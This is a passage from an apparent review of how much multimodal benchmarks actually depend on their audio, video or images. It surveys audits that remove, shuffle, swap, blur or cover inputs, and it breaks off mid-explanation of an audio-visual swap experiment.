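A model can lose many points when the audio is removed and still score well without it. *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that Qwen3-Omni-Flash lost 24.9 points without the recordings and concludes that knowledge and shortcuts are "fundamentally insufficient" to do well. The model still scored 47.2%. On MMAU, models lost almost the same amount, 24.0 points, but Foo and colleagues took this as evidence of a strong text prior. The two papers differ mainly in whether they emphasize the drop or the remaining score. If GlobeAudio's chance level is 25%, the model kept 47% of its above-chance accuracy, slightly more than the average on MMAU.

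Refusals can also make an audio benchmark seem to depend on the sound more than it does. On *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark with a chance level of 23.05%, the text-only model Gemma-4-31B scored 23.8%, but it refused to answer 53% of the questions. Guessing at random on those questions would have raised its score to about 36%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 41.0%. *ESCUCHA* sensibly recommends the higher score as the baseline for future tests.

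Questions generated from musical scores come closer to requiring the music. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) uses templates such as "What is the 2nd interval in the bass line?" and computes the answers from the score. It also includes the option "none of the other options is correct", which is the right answer exactly as often as chance would suggest. Two Gemini models did clearly worse without the music or with noise, but stayed above the 20% chance level. Sourada and colleagues think that better wrong options would lower these scores further.

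Without the audio, accuracy on AuDiR does fall to about chance. The benchmark has 201 four-option items, such as estimating a car's speed from the change in pitch as it passes a microphone. For numerical questions like this one, the builders divided the range of answers so that each option is correct about equally often. They also balanced the position of the right answer. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 23.9% when it received the question and the relevant rule of physics or music but no audio. The fair comparison is with the 31.3% it scored when it received both the rule and the recording.

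That is a difference of about 15 items, and on a test this small 31.3% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Wei and colleagues also gave the model a written statement of what there was to hear, such as the two pitches of the engine, it scored 98.5%. The questions are therefore solvable, which makes the low blind score meaningful, and the model's main difficulty seems to be getting the information out of the sound. Only one model has taken the test so far, and others may score differently without the sound, since blind scores on MMAU ranged from 28% to 61% across models.

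## Video benchmarks tested with part of the picture or sound

Testers can remove more from a video than from a photograph or a recording. They can take away the whole video, leave a single frame, shuffle the frames, or mute the soundtrack. Two earlier audits gave reasons to run such tests. *Lost in Time* reports that world knowledge, single frames and revealing wording are often enough to solve the most widely used video benchmarks. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) adds that even questions that require the picture can often be answered without knowing the order of events.

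### Five levels of access

Song and colleagues ran a much larger audit for Video-Index. They sampled up to 300 questions from each of 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks, none of which requires sound, and attacked the questions at five levels. A success at one level also counts as a success at every later level.

| Level | What the attackers receive | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
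| Options | The answer options alone | 17 |
| Text | The question and the options | 13 |
| Pool | Other items from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| Never broken | – | 38 |

A benchmark breaks at the first level where some attacker scores within five points of the reference accuracy, which is normally Gemini 3.5 Flash's score when given 32 frames in order. If Gemini scores 60%, an attacker needs at least 55%. By this rule, 35 of the 115 benchmarks break before any attacker is given a frame.

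Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the attackers at the text level. One MMR-V question is about choosing a suitable title for a video, and both models chose "Black Mirror - Social Credit System" without seeing the video. The other ten options are generic phrases such as "Navigating Social Standards". At the pool level, one attacker copies the answer to the most similar earlier question. This works in TimeScope, which repeats a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, first with a three-minute video and then with an hour-long one, and keeps the same six options and correct answer.

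Some benchmarks break because they are hard for Gemini, not because they contain shortcuts. If Gemini scores 29% on four-option questions, an attacker needs only 24%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The benchmark therefore breaks at the first level even if its options contain no clue. Song and colleagues note that option-level breaks are especially common where the reference accuracy is close to chance.

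The reference can also be low because Gemini is given too few frames. In an hour-long video, 32 frames are almost two minutes apart. Song and colleagues used 128 frames for long videos when the 32-frame score was near chance, but more frames often helped even when it wasn't. Of the 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, 18 gained five points or more with more frames. Some long-video benchmarks might therefore survive longer if the reference used more frames.

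In one frame-level test, a small captioning model described each of the 32 frames without knowing the question, and Claude Opus 5 answered from the descriptions. Its answers scored within five points of the reference on 23 of 78 benchmarks, compared with 8 when the input was a single frame. A single frame beat the best text-only attacker by a median of only 3.3 points.

Captions contain visual information from the whole video, so a benchmark that a model can solve from captions alone may still require visual information. For example, one NExT-QA question is why a blade stopped moving, and the answer options are a baby, a lady, a girl, a man or the battery. The captions mention a man and a small drone in a garden, but no baby, lady or girl. Claude correctly chose the man from the captions, but chose the battery when given only a single frame.

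On nine benchmarks, Claude scored higher using the captions than Gemini, the reference, did using the frames. The captions came from those same frames, so they could not have contained more information. Claude may simply reason better than Gemini. Testing one model on both the captions and the frames would separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the model.

### Newer benchmarks break earlier

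Among the 26 benchmarks released through 2024, 5 (19%) break before any visual input. Among the 89 released in 2025 and 2026, 30 (34%) do. The rise comes entirely from the text and pool levels:

| First break | Through 2024 (26) | 2025 and 2026 (89) |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 4 (15%) | 13 (15%) |
| Text | 1 (4%) | 12 (13%) |
| Pool | 0 | 5 (6%) |

Song and colleagues suggest that language models are responsible, because recent benchmark builders use them to write or refine questions and answers. A model may include enough information in the wording to reveal the answer, or repeat the same patterns across items. The rate of option-level breaks has stayed flat, which fits this explanation less well, because the explanation also predicts more answer options that give away the answer.

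The audit does not sort benchmarks by whether people or models wrote the questions, so release year serves as a proxy for authorship. Other things may have changed over the same period. For instance, models can often answer reasoning and knowledge benchmarks from text or captions alone, so a larger share of these benchmarks among recent releases would produce a similar rise. Song and colleagues report that the rise persists when they count only the attacks that match what each benchmark claims to test. Comparing human-written and model-written benchmarks from the same year would be more direct.

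The older group also has only 26 benchmarks, so four more breaks would have raised its rate to 35% and closed the gap. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups is about −4 to 33 points. The evidence for a difference is a little stronger at the text and pool levels. If the 18 breaks at those levels had fallen at random among the 115 benchmarks, the older group would have had one or none about 5% of the time. But this comparison uses only the two levels where the difference appeared, so it overstates the evidence. The audit is stronger evidence that many recent benchmarks have these problems than that older ones had fewer.

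### The same questions with a black screen

Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, replaced every frame with a black image and kept the question and options. The resulting Visual Dependency Gap is the input gain computed item by item. It is +1 if the model is right only with the real video, −1 if it is right only with the black screen, and 0 otherwise. Lee tested twenty models, three of them in most detail. On 600 questions from Video-MME, with 100 of each type, the average gaps for those three models, in points, were:

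| Question type | Lowest of three models | Highest of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute perception | 38 | 46 |
| Object recognition | 25 | 48 |
| Reading text | 23 | 33 |
| Action recognition | 21 | 32 |
| Action reasoning | 16 | 23 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0 | 9 |

With about 100 questions per cell, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, but the top and bottom rows still differ clearly. The same models would show a large input gain on a test made mostly of attribute questions and almost none on a test made mostly of temporal questions.

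As with images, a small gap can arise because the text hints at the answer or because the model makes weak use of the video, and both may apply to temporal reasoning. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 54.5% on these questions with the video, so it must have scored at least 45% with the black screen, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The wording evidently helped the model a good deal, and the video added little.

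The gap between question types is even wider in MVBench, another video benchmark. Models shown a black screen scored 86% on scene-transition questions but 28% on questions about changes of state. Unbalanced answer positions cannot explain the gap, because the state-change questions are more unbalanced. According to Lee, the gap arises because scene-transition questions name the event they ask about, while the state-change questions do not reveal what happened.

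Lee also concludes that a model's accuracy and its dependence on the video can vary separately. On MVBench, InternVL2-8B was clearly more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B with the video, but the two models did not differ detectably with the black screen. However, this result suggests that InternVL2-8B's higher score did reflect better use of the video. The Video-MME results fit Lee's conclusion better, because the same two models had similar accuracy with the video but clearly different accuracy with the black screen. That combination appeared in only half of Lee's resampled versions of the data, so it may not hold up on a larger sample.

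### Does the order of the frames matter?

In Song and colleagues' audit of 51 benchmarks, a model kept a median of 96% of its full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when it saw only a continuous tenth of the video. For a model that scores 60% on four-option questions with the full video, correcting for chance would lower these shares to 93% and 62%.

Still, 93% is a lot to keep, and these benchmarks had already passed the earlier levels. In one MVBench question, Gemini predicted a person's next action correctly from shuffled frames. The objects in a room can make one action more likely than another even if the model doesn't know what happened last.

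The audit's 96% median probably reflects mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, the smaller of the two models in the shuffling test, rather than Gemini 3.5 Flash. On any benchmark where Gemini kept at least 96% of its reference accuracy, it would have lost at most four points, and the benchmark would have broken at the order level. If 96% were Gemini's median, at least half of the 51 benchmarks would have broken at that level, but no more than 15 did. Gemini therefore seems to depend more on frame order than the 96% implies.

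Lee also found that frame order contributed almost nothing in sixteen open-weight models. Lee compared a black screen, one frame, shuffled frames and the original video, and most of the benefit came from seeing a variety of frames. The result for temporal questions did not change when the videos were sampled at rates from 0.5 to 24 frames per second, so widely spaced frames were not the cause.

Such results may mean that the questions do not require order, or that the models are bad at using it. Benchmarks presented as tests of temporal reasoning help show which is true. Song and colleagues identified 15, of which seven remained at the order level. On six of those seven, accuracy fell by at least a quarter. Many benchmarks therefore do not require order, but at least one of the audit's models can use it when it is needed.

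A correct answer from shuffled frames is weaker evidence that a particular question doesn't need temporal context. In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) had people review 1,758 questions that only the shuffling test had flagged, and the reviewers decided that 804 of them (46%) did need temporal context. One question asks what a baseball umpire did after the second ball, and the answer is that he got down on one knee. A model can pick that option if kneeling is the only listed action it sees, but a person would need to know when it happened. A model may also work out the original order from the frames.

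### How many items are solvable under some restriction?

Lim and colleagues combined six tests to estimate how many items in 14 video benchmarks a model can solve "without visual input or temporal context". Three tests replace the picture with text, giving the model the question and options alone, or with either a transcript of the soundtrack or captions. The other three use the middle frame, shuffled frames, or a CLIP-type model that matches separate frames to the text and does not model time. The researchers ran three models on each test and flagged an item if all three answered it correctly in at least one test. They flagged 54% of the items.

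The share depends heavily on how many models have to agree. The last column below assumes that every model guesses independently in all six tests, at the average chance level of 25.63%.

| Correct models required in a test | Items flagged | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 92.7% | 99% |
| At least two | 81% | 66% |
| All three | 54% | 10% |

Eighteen random guesses per item would flag even more than 92.7% of items, so that figure cannot support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that dataset builders paid too little attention to space and time. The 54% is much more informative, although models that favour the same options would agree by chance more often than assumed in the table.

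The 54% also mixes different kinds of items. Shuffling flagged 8,280 and the text-only test flagged 2,751, with some overlap. Many of the flagged items therefore require a model to see the video, though not in order, and the share that needs no picture is much smaller than 54%.

Lim and colleagues tested other models on the flagged items under normal conditions, and those models answered correctly 76% of the time on average. A model given the full video could therefore still get an item wrong even when three other models had answered it using a shortcut in a restricted test.

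### Accident videos that lower the score

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) examined four traffic-accident benchmarks in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*. On one of them, MM-AU, removing the video improved accuracy. MM-AU is a driving dataset unrelated to the audio benchmark MMAU, though its name sometimes appears without the hyphen.

The audit measures the Blind Gap (the blind score minus chance) and the Visual Gain (the same as the input gain). On MM-AU, the Blind Gap reached 40.33 points. All four vision-language models had a negative Visual Gain, and giving them more frames lowered their accuracy further. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* also reports that text-only language models matched or beat several of the vision-language models.

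The frames seem to have led the models away from correct answers that the text had suggested, since frames that were merely useless would have left accuracy about the same. The models gained about 11 to 12 points from the video on TrafficQA, another of the four benchmarks, so difficulty with accident footage in general cannot fully explain the result. The Blind Gap on TrafficQA stayed below nine points, so MM-AU's questions evidently reveal more about the answers, though its videos may also be harder to interpret.

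*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* covers recent open-weight models, and a stronger model might well benefit from the same footage. But a developer choosing among these four models would learn little from their MM-AU scores about which one understands accidents best, which is a serious defect in a test of a driving task.

### What a single silent frame can answer

Video-Index leaves out benchmarks that require sound, so it cannot show whether questions about soundtracks require listening. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (Kim and Seo, 2025) tested ten video benchmarks for this. Kim and Seo gave GPT-4o only the middle frame of each video, with no sound, and asked each question twice at different temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. An item counted as answerable if both replies were correct.

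GPT-4o passed about 76% of the items in AVQA, a benchmark meant to test hearing and sight together. It passed about 80% in TempCompass, which tests temporal understanding, and 45% in Music-AVQA, whose skewed answers are discussed in the section on counting. It passed only 4% in WorldSense and 1% in AVSpeakerBench, which asks questions such as who speaks most quietly.

The two low figures do not mean that nearly all the remaining items require sound. On four-option questions, a model guessing at random would be right twice on 6% of items if it guessed afresh each time and on 25% if it repeated its guess. GPT-4o probably declined to answer many questions, and Kim and Seo chose not to count refusals as correct. A silent video also contains more than one frame. LLaVA-Video, which receives no sound, scored 39.7% on WorldSense and 38.5% after Kim and Seo removed the items that GPT-4o had passed.

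### Why developers left out the sound

An audio encoder turns sound into a form that a language model can process. Good encoders have existed for years, but the main LLaVA and Qwen-VL models receive video without its soundtrack. Kim and Seo attribute this to the benchmarks that developers used to compare models, such as ActivityNetQA, NExT-QA and TempCompass, which do not require listening. An encoder made a model slower and more expensive without raising its score on these tests, so developers routinely left it out, and later research concentrated on vision.

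This history is plausible, but Kim and Seo did not test it directly, and the computation that sound requires could explain much of the neglect even if benchmarks played no part. At the usual rate of 25 tokens per second, an hour of sound takes up about 90,000 tokens, the units of input that a language model processes. Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes the soundtrack, took 4.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.0 second for LLaVA-Video.

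To measure what listening adds, Kim and Seo trained versions of the same model with and without an audio encoder, compressing the sound to one token per second. They compared the versions on the full benchmarks and again without the items answerable from one silent frame. Audio helped clearly on five benchmarks after filtering:

| Benchmark | Gain from audio, all items | Gain from audio, filtered items |
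|---|---|---|
| AVSpeakerBench | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| WorldSense | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Video-MME | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| LongVideoBench | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| AVQA | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Audio also added 1.3 points on the full set of a sixth benchmark, VideoMMMU. On ActivityNetQA, Music-AVQA and TempCompass, audio made no difference or lowered the score slightly, both before and after filtering. The result for Music-AVQA may be due more to the encoder, which mainly handles speech, than to the questions.

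Filtering changed the gains from audio only slightly. If audio had been no use on the 76% of AVQA items that were removed, the 0.8-point gain on the full set would have come entirely from the remaining quarter, where it would have been about 3.3 points. The actual gain there was 1.4 points. Either audio also helped on items that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, or these small differences are partly noise. Single-frame shortcuts were therefore not hiding a large benefit from audio, at least for this model.

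On Video-MME, the gain after filtering was 0.6 points for short videos, 1.8 for medium ones and 4.4 for long ones. The model always received 32 frames, so it missed more of the picture in long videos. Some of the benefit probably came from sound making up for the missing frames, and a model that saw more frames might not need that help.

### Do omni-modal benchmarks need both sound and picture?

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three audio-visual benchmarks using the text alone, the text and sound, or the text and silent video. One of the benchmarks, *OmniVideoBench* (2025), was built with "a strong emphasis on modality complementarity". For each kind of input, a different pair of models answered every question twice. The table gives the percentage of questions that both models answered correctly both times.

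| Benchmark | Text only | Audio only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 28.4 | 25.6 | 29.4 |
| WorldSense | 14.4 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| OmniVideoBench | 16.0 | 8.2 | about 12 |

Daily-Omni is clearly the easiest to answer from one input. OmniVideoBench seems to require sound and picture together more often, but its text reveals slightly more about the answers than WorldSense's does. One OmniVideoBench item asks why a video evokes peace and prosperity, and the correct option says that the song's meaning matches the visuals. Two wrong options mention only the song or only the picture. A model can rule them out because the benchmark's questions are meant to require both.

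Requiring four correct answers limits lucky guesses, but it also means the result can't exceed the weaker model's score. Given only the sound from Daily-Omni, Audio-Flamingo-3 answered 30.2% of the questions correctly both times, and Qwen3-Omni 57.9%. The 25.6% in the table is therefore a poor measure of how well a strong audio model can do without the picture. Hu and colleagues call the percentages diagnostic indicators and warn against reading them as shares of flawed questions.

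The two audits seem to disagree about WorldSense. Kim and Seo say it already requires audio, because GPT-4o could answer only 4% of its items from one silent frame. Hu and colleagues cite it as a benchmark with many shortcuts, because their models could answer 14.4% of items from the text alone. The difference in input can't explain GPT-4o's lower score, since it had the text as well as a frame. Hu and colleagues' later audit used newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash, which may have learned more facts. One WorldSense question is about a swimmer's recorded time, which a model can answer from memory. GPT-4o also probably refused some questions, which would have lowered its score.

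Both results are lower bounds on what a model can answer without the full input, so the higher one is more informative. Between 15.7% and 44.3% of WorldSense items are consistently answerable from at least one restricted input, depending on how much the three columns overlap. In both audits, though, WorldSense has fewer such items than the worst benchmark, which is TempCompass in Kim and Seo's study and Daily-Omni in Hu and colleagues'.

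Models that use audio poorly can also make sound seem unnecessary, because adding it to a benchmark may raise their scores only slightly. *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 omni-modal models and found that most did better on tasks that depend mainly on vision than on those that depend mainly on sound. Combining the two inputs is also hard. *AVTRACE* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models whether the sound and picture of a clip were synchronised, and all five scored below the 55.6% they would have got by always answering "no". Two of them received only the first 30 seconds of each clip, but the other three had no such limit.

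On EvaOmni, MiMo-V2.5 scored 30.0% with the sound alone, 26.8% with the picture alone and 56.8% with both. Replacing the sound with a transcript lowered the combined score to 48.7%, so some of the benefit may have come from tone of voice and other sounds that a transcript leaves out. Hu and colleagues had used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni to find questions answerable from a single input, then revised those questions. Their finding that few such questions remain is not fully independent of that screening, because they measured it with the same two models. MiMo-V2.5 had no part in the screening, so its low scores from sound or picture alone are better evidence that EvaOmni needs both.

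## Experiments that swap or alter the image, sound or question

A blind score partly reflects how a model reacts to a missing image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave models yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with a single noise image or a single photograph of a cat. Three models that do use real X-rays then answered "no" to every question they answered. They kept the 25 to 41% of their correct answers where "no" was right, and would have kept more on a test with more healthy patients. When one of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, received no image at all, it answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64% of its correct answers.

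Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem because the model still receives a familiar kind of input. For the same reason, Madaan and colleagues shuffle images and questions among a benchmark's items, which leaves each image and question unchanged and breaks only the match between them.

Swapping the picture measures something slightly different from deleting it, because a wrong picture can mislead the model. If the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the picture shows a red bus, a model that looks at the bus might say "red", while a model with no picture would say "yellow". The score after a swap can therefore be lower than the score the model would get from the text alone.

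### Shuffled images and questions on 23 benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues ran four conditions on 23 benchmarks in multiple-choice form:

| Condition | Image | Question | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | its own | its own | normal accuracy |
| Image shuffled | another item's | its own | what the text gives |
| Question shuffled | its own | another item's | what the image gives |
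| Both shuffled | another item's | another item's | the baseline |

The paper's examples seem to keep the original answer options, so "the image alone" means the image plus the options. If the options also stay when both inputs are shuffled, the baseline includes any accuracy a model can get from the options alone, which would make it a better comparison than a theoretical 25%.

With the right question and a wrong image, the models beat this baseline on many benchmarks:

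| Benchmark | Points above baseline from the text |
|---|---|
| AI2D | 34.94 |
| GQA | 26 |
| ScienceQA | 17.5 |
| TextVQA | 12.19 |
| ChartQA | 11.69 |
| MMMU | 11.35 |

TextVQA is a surprising entry, because its questions are about words that appear in photographs.

Only MME, POPE, COCO and V* depended solely on the combination of image and question. MME covers 14 tasks, mostly in perception. POPE tests whether models report objects that are not there, COCO tests object recognition, and V* covers small details in high-resolution images. These findings are averages, and results varied within test sets. On COCO's questions about relative location, the models did well from the text, probably because some objects usually sit above or beside others. In ScienceQA, the text accounted for most of the accuracy on questions for grades 10 to 12.

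These scores come from a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The vote should reduce the influence of any one model's biases, but models from the same family may share them. Madaan and colleagues therefore also ran LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on some of the benchmarks, and the same dependencies appeared. It is therefore reasonable to treat the dependencies as properties of the test sets, although their size varies with the model. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller ones, both with the paired inputs and with either input shuffled.

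### Answers from the image without the question

On MMBench, the models scored 41 points above the baseline with the right image and the wrong question. Madaan and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in TextVQA, ChartQA, SEED-Bench, MMMU-Pro, MMVP, Q-Bench and MMStar. Several of these sets were designed to stop models from guessing from the text. Madaan and colleagues conclude that such efforts replaced a text shortcut with an image shortcut. Their data show that the image shortcuts exist, but to show that these efforts created them, one would need to compare the same items before and after they were changed.

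An image shortcut differs from a text shortcut because the model still has to use the image. Given a photograph of a zebra and the options "zebra", "lion", "goat" and "tractor", a model can choose correctly without reading "Which animal is this?", because the options imply the question. Its answer is good evidence that it recognised the zebra but no evidence that it understood the question. This hardly matters in a test of object recognition, but it does in a test of reasoning about a picture.

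A test builder could block the shortcut with wrong options that are also true of the picture, such as four objects that all appear in it. But true options also give hints to a text-only model, as they did in MuChoMusic.

### A caption in place of the picture

Testers can also replace an image with a description of it. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, did this with eight vision-language models on nine benchmarks, using captions from InternVL3-14B. In roughly a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. The results for two models of similar size on MMMU, partly recalculated from the published ratios, were:

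| Model | Image | Caption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 45.3 | 57.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

The two models score almost the same when given only the text. Adding the image raises Qwen's score by 11.5 points and lowers InternVL's by 2.3. Qwen's gain shows that the images help with MMMU questions, so InternVL's near-zero input gain alone would wrongly suggest that the benchmark does not need them.

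Fu and colleagues suggest that InternVL3.5 recalls MMMU answers from its training and that the image interferes. Recall could explain the 47.6% without an image, but not why a caption adds almost ten points. The pictures evidently contain information that InternVL could use but fails to extract. The lack of improvement with images therefore points to a weakness in the model, whereas the high score without them is evidence about MMMU.

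### POPE needs a picture, but a rough one will do

POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Shuffling either the images or the questions brings models to about chance, so the test requires a picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the picture it requires. A vision-language model converts an image into a few hundred vectors, called image tokens, each of which starts from one patch of the picture. Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of these tokens before they reached the language part of the model, and accuracy fell by only about 3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

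That result understates how much of the image the models need, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. When they blacked out 75% of the image itself, the same two models lost 18 points.

The make-up of POPE partly hides even this larger drop, because half the correct answers are "no". The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 questions. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third possible answer, but this model never gave it.

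| Image | All questions | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 95 | 99 |
| Half blacked out | 86 | 74 | 99 |
| Three-quarters blacked out | 77 | 58 | 96 |
| Mostly noise | 70 | 46 | 93 |
| None | 50 | 0 | 100 |

As more of the image is removed, the model answers "no" more often, which is correct for every absent object. With three-quarters of the image gone, it misses 42% of the objects that were originally there, but its overall accuracy is still 77%. Lan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small for such severe damage, although it was not small on questions about objects that were in the original image.

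They then altered only the object named in the question. One version blacked out the object's exact shape, another blacked out a rectangle around it, and a third used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Outline black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
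| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

A "yes" is not clearly wrong in the two middle columns, because a black shape like a glove on a baseball player's hand is probably a glove, and a person might say so too. The last column is stronger evidence, if the edit left no second copy of the object in the scene. On ordinary POPE questions about absent objects, these models wrongly answer "yes" 1 to 12% of the time. After the replacement, they do so 27 to 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene suggests the object.

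Altering or removing the image changed the models' probabilities more than their answers, many of which stayed "yes" with weaker support. Lan and colleagues measured the margin log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model prefers "yes". It averaged 4.56 with the original image, 2.20 with the outline blacked out, 1.05 with the object replaced and −0.14 with no image.

Changing the answer format made little difference. Only Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B used the "unknown" option often, on 78% and 81% of questions when the image was mostly noise, but they never used it when there was no image. Lan and colleagues also reworded the questions to ask openly which objects were present, and measured where the object's name ranked among the possible first words of the answer. Its median rank fell from 85 with the original image to 458 after the replacement. They interpret the low initial rank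 as a sign that models represent the object weakly. But an open answer can begin with many other words, including the names of other objects, so the fall in rank is more informative than the initial rank.

These results are compatible with Madaan and colleagues' finding that POPE depends on the combination of image and question. Shuffling replaces the whole scene, so even a model that only recognised a kitchen and assumed it contained a spoon would fall to chance when shown a beach instead. POPE therefore requires some vision, but the results with edited images show that a general impression of the scene is often enough to answer correctly.

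### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured the effect of such edits on individual items. A detector located the thing named in the question, and Zhang blurred that region. The Visual Sensitivity Index compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after:

VSI = KL( p(next word | image, question) ‖ p(next word | blurred image, question) )

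KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Zhang counts an item as insensitive if the index is below 0.05. With natural logarithms, the index reaches 0.05 when the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to about 78%.

Across three benchmarks (POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench), the six models were insensitive to the regional blur on 40 to 97% of items. They still used the images to some extent. On a set of 200 items, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the regional blur on 41.5%, but to a blur of the whole image on only 6%.

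Even a careful viewer would give the same answer to some questions after an image is blurred. Blur should not make anyone see a spoon that isn't there, and a blurred bus still looks like a bus. Zhang reports that a simple classifier using the models' own image encoders could tell blurred images from clean ones 72 to 79% of the time, while the top answer changed on only 2 to 11% of the same items. Zhang concludes that the encoder detects the change but the language part doesn't use that information. But a blur can be detectable without removing the evidence for the answer. Zhang had also selected these 83 items because the blur barely affected one of the models.

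Zhang calls the gap "a property of samples, not of models", because different models tended to be insensitive to the same items. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.40, and it was higher on POPE (0.55) than on MMVP (0.34) or HallusionBench (0.32). With a correlation of 0.40, models can still differ a lot in which items they are insensitive to. Part of the correlation may also come from the detector, because all the models received the same blurred regions. If the detector chose the wrong region, the blurring was unlikely to change any model's answer.

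Insensitive items can have higher or lower error rates than sensitive ones, depending on the benchmark. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of items wrong in the fifth with the lowest index and none in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, its error rates were 15% in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. A low index is therefore only a reason to inspect an item.

### Swapped and covered chest X-rays

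A model may change its answer in response to any new image, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that it read the image correctly. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore made two swaps. One replaced the X-ray with another patient's X-ray that had the same correct answer, and the other used an X-ray with the opposite correct answer. A model that read X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second. The difference between the two rates of change is zero for any model that gives the same answer to every image.

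They also covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding and, as a control, a region of the same size elsewhere. The table gives each model's overall accuracy and the percentage of its correct answers that changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer, new patient | Opposite answer, new patient | Marked region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
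| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | – | – |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed with the images, but about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. Its entries for the covered regions are missing because it had only 25 correct answers there. The other three models used the X-rays, yet about half of their initially correct answers stayed the same when the correct answer was reversed. All five models received the same questions and X-rays, so these differences come from the models.

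The accuracy column also depends on how the test was assembled. Of the test's 2,548 questions, 452 are about findings that are present, so the correct answer is always "yes". A medical language model that received no X-rays scored 91.8% on those questions. It scored 46.4% on another 1,400 questions, of which 650 have "yes" as the correct answer. Its overall score of 55.3% was higher than the scores of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral, which received the images.

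Three radiologists read some of the same X-rays. On a balanced set of 200, two of them scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored 50 to 73%. On a set of 80 where every finding was present, LLaVA-Med answered "yes" every time and scored 100%, while the three radiologists scored 59 to 81%. A comparison on the second set alone would have ranked a model that gives the same answer to every question above all three radiologists.

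When the marked region was covered, one of the two radiologists changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. Lotfinia and colleagues had told them to judge from the rest of the image, and disease is often visible outside a marked rectangle. The three models that used the X-rays changed 20.5 to 27.7% on the same cases, which is between the two radiologists' rates. An unchanged answer after a region is covered is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the image, and the same caution applies to the blacked-out objects in POPE.

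The swaps are more convincing, but two patients who differ in one finding usually differ in other ways too, such as medical devices, other diseases and the position in which the X-ray was taken. A model could answer from those differences without detecting the finding, much as a model could answer POPE from the scene. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See? (2026)* uses a stricter swap, replacing the original image with one that looks similar but has a different correct answer. This leaves fewer other differences for a model to use.

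### Crossing the image with the sound

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, tested omni-modal models on MUSIC-AVQA by swapping both images and sounds between clips. They paired clips that share a question but have different answers. For "Is there a cello sound?", one clip might contain a cello and the other might not. Combining each clip's image with each clip's sound gives four versions of the test item.

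For each version they computed the margin m = log p(yes) − log p(no). The margins below are invented:

| | Cello in the sound | No cello in the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello in the image | 4 | 1 |
| No cello in the image | 2 | −3 |

The correct answer depends only on the column. This imaginary model wrongly answers "yes" in the top right cell, where a cello is visible but silent.

The audio effect is the average change in the margin when the sound is swapped, and the image effect is the average change when the image is swapped:

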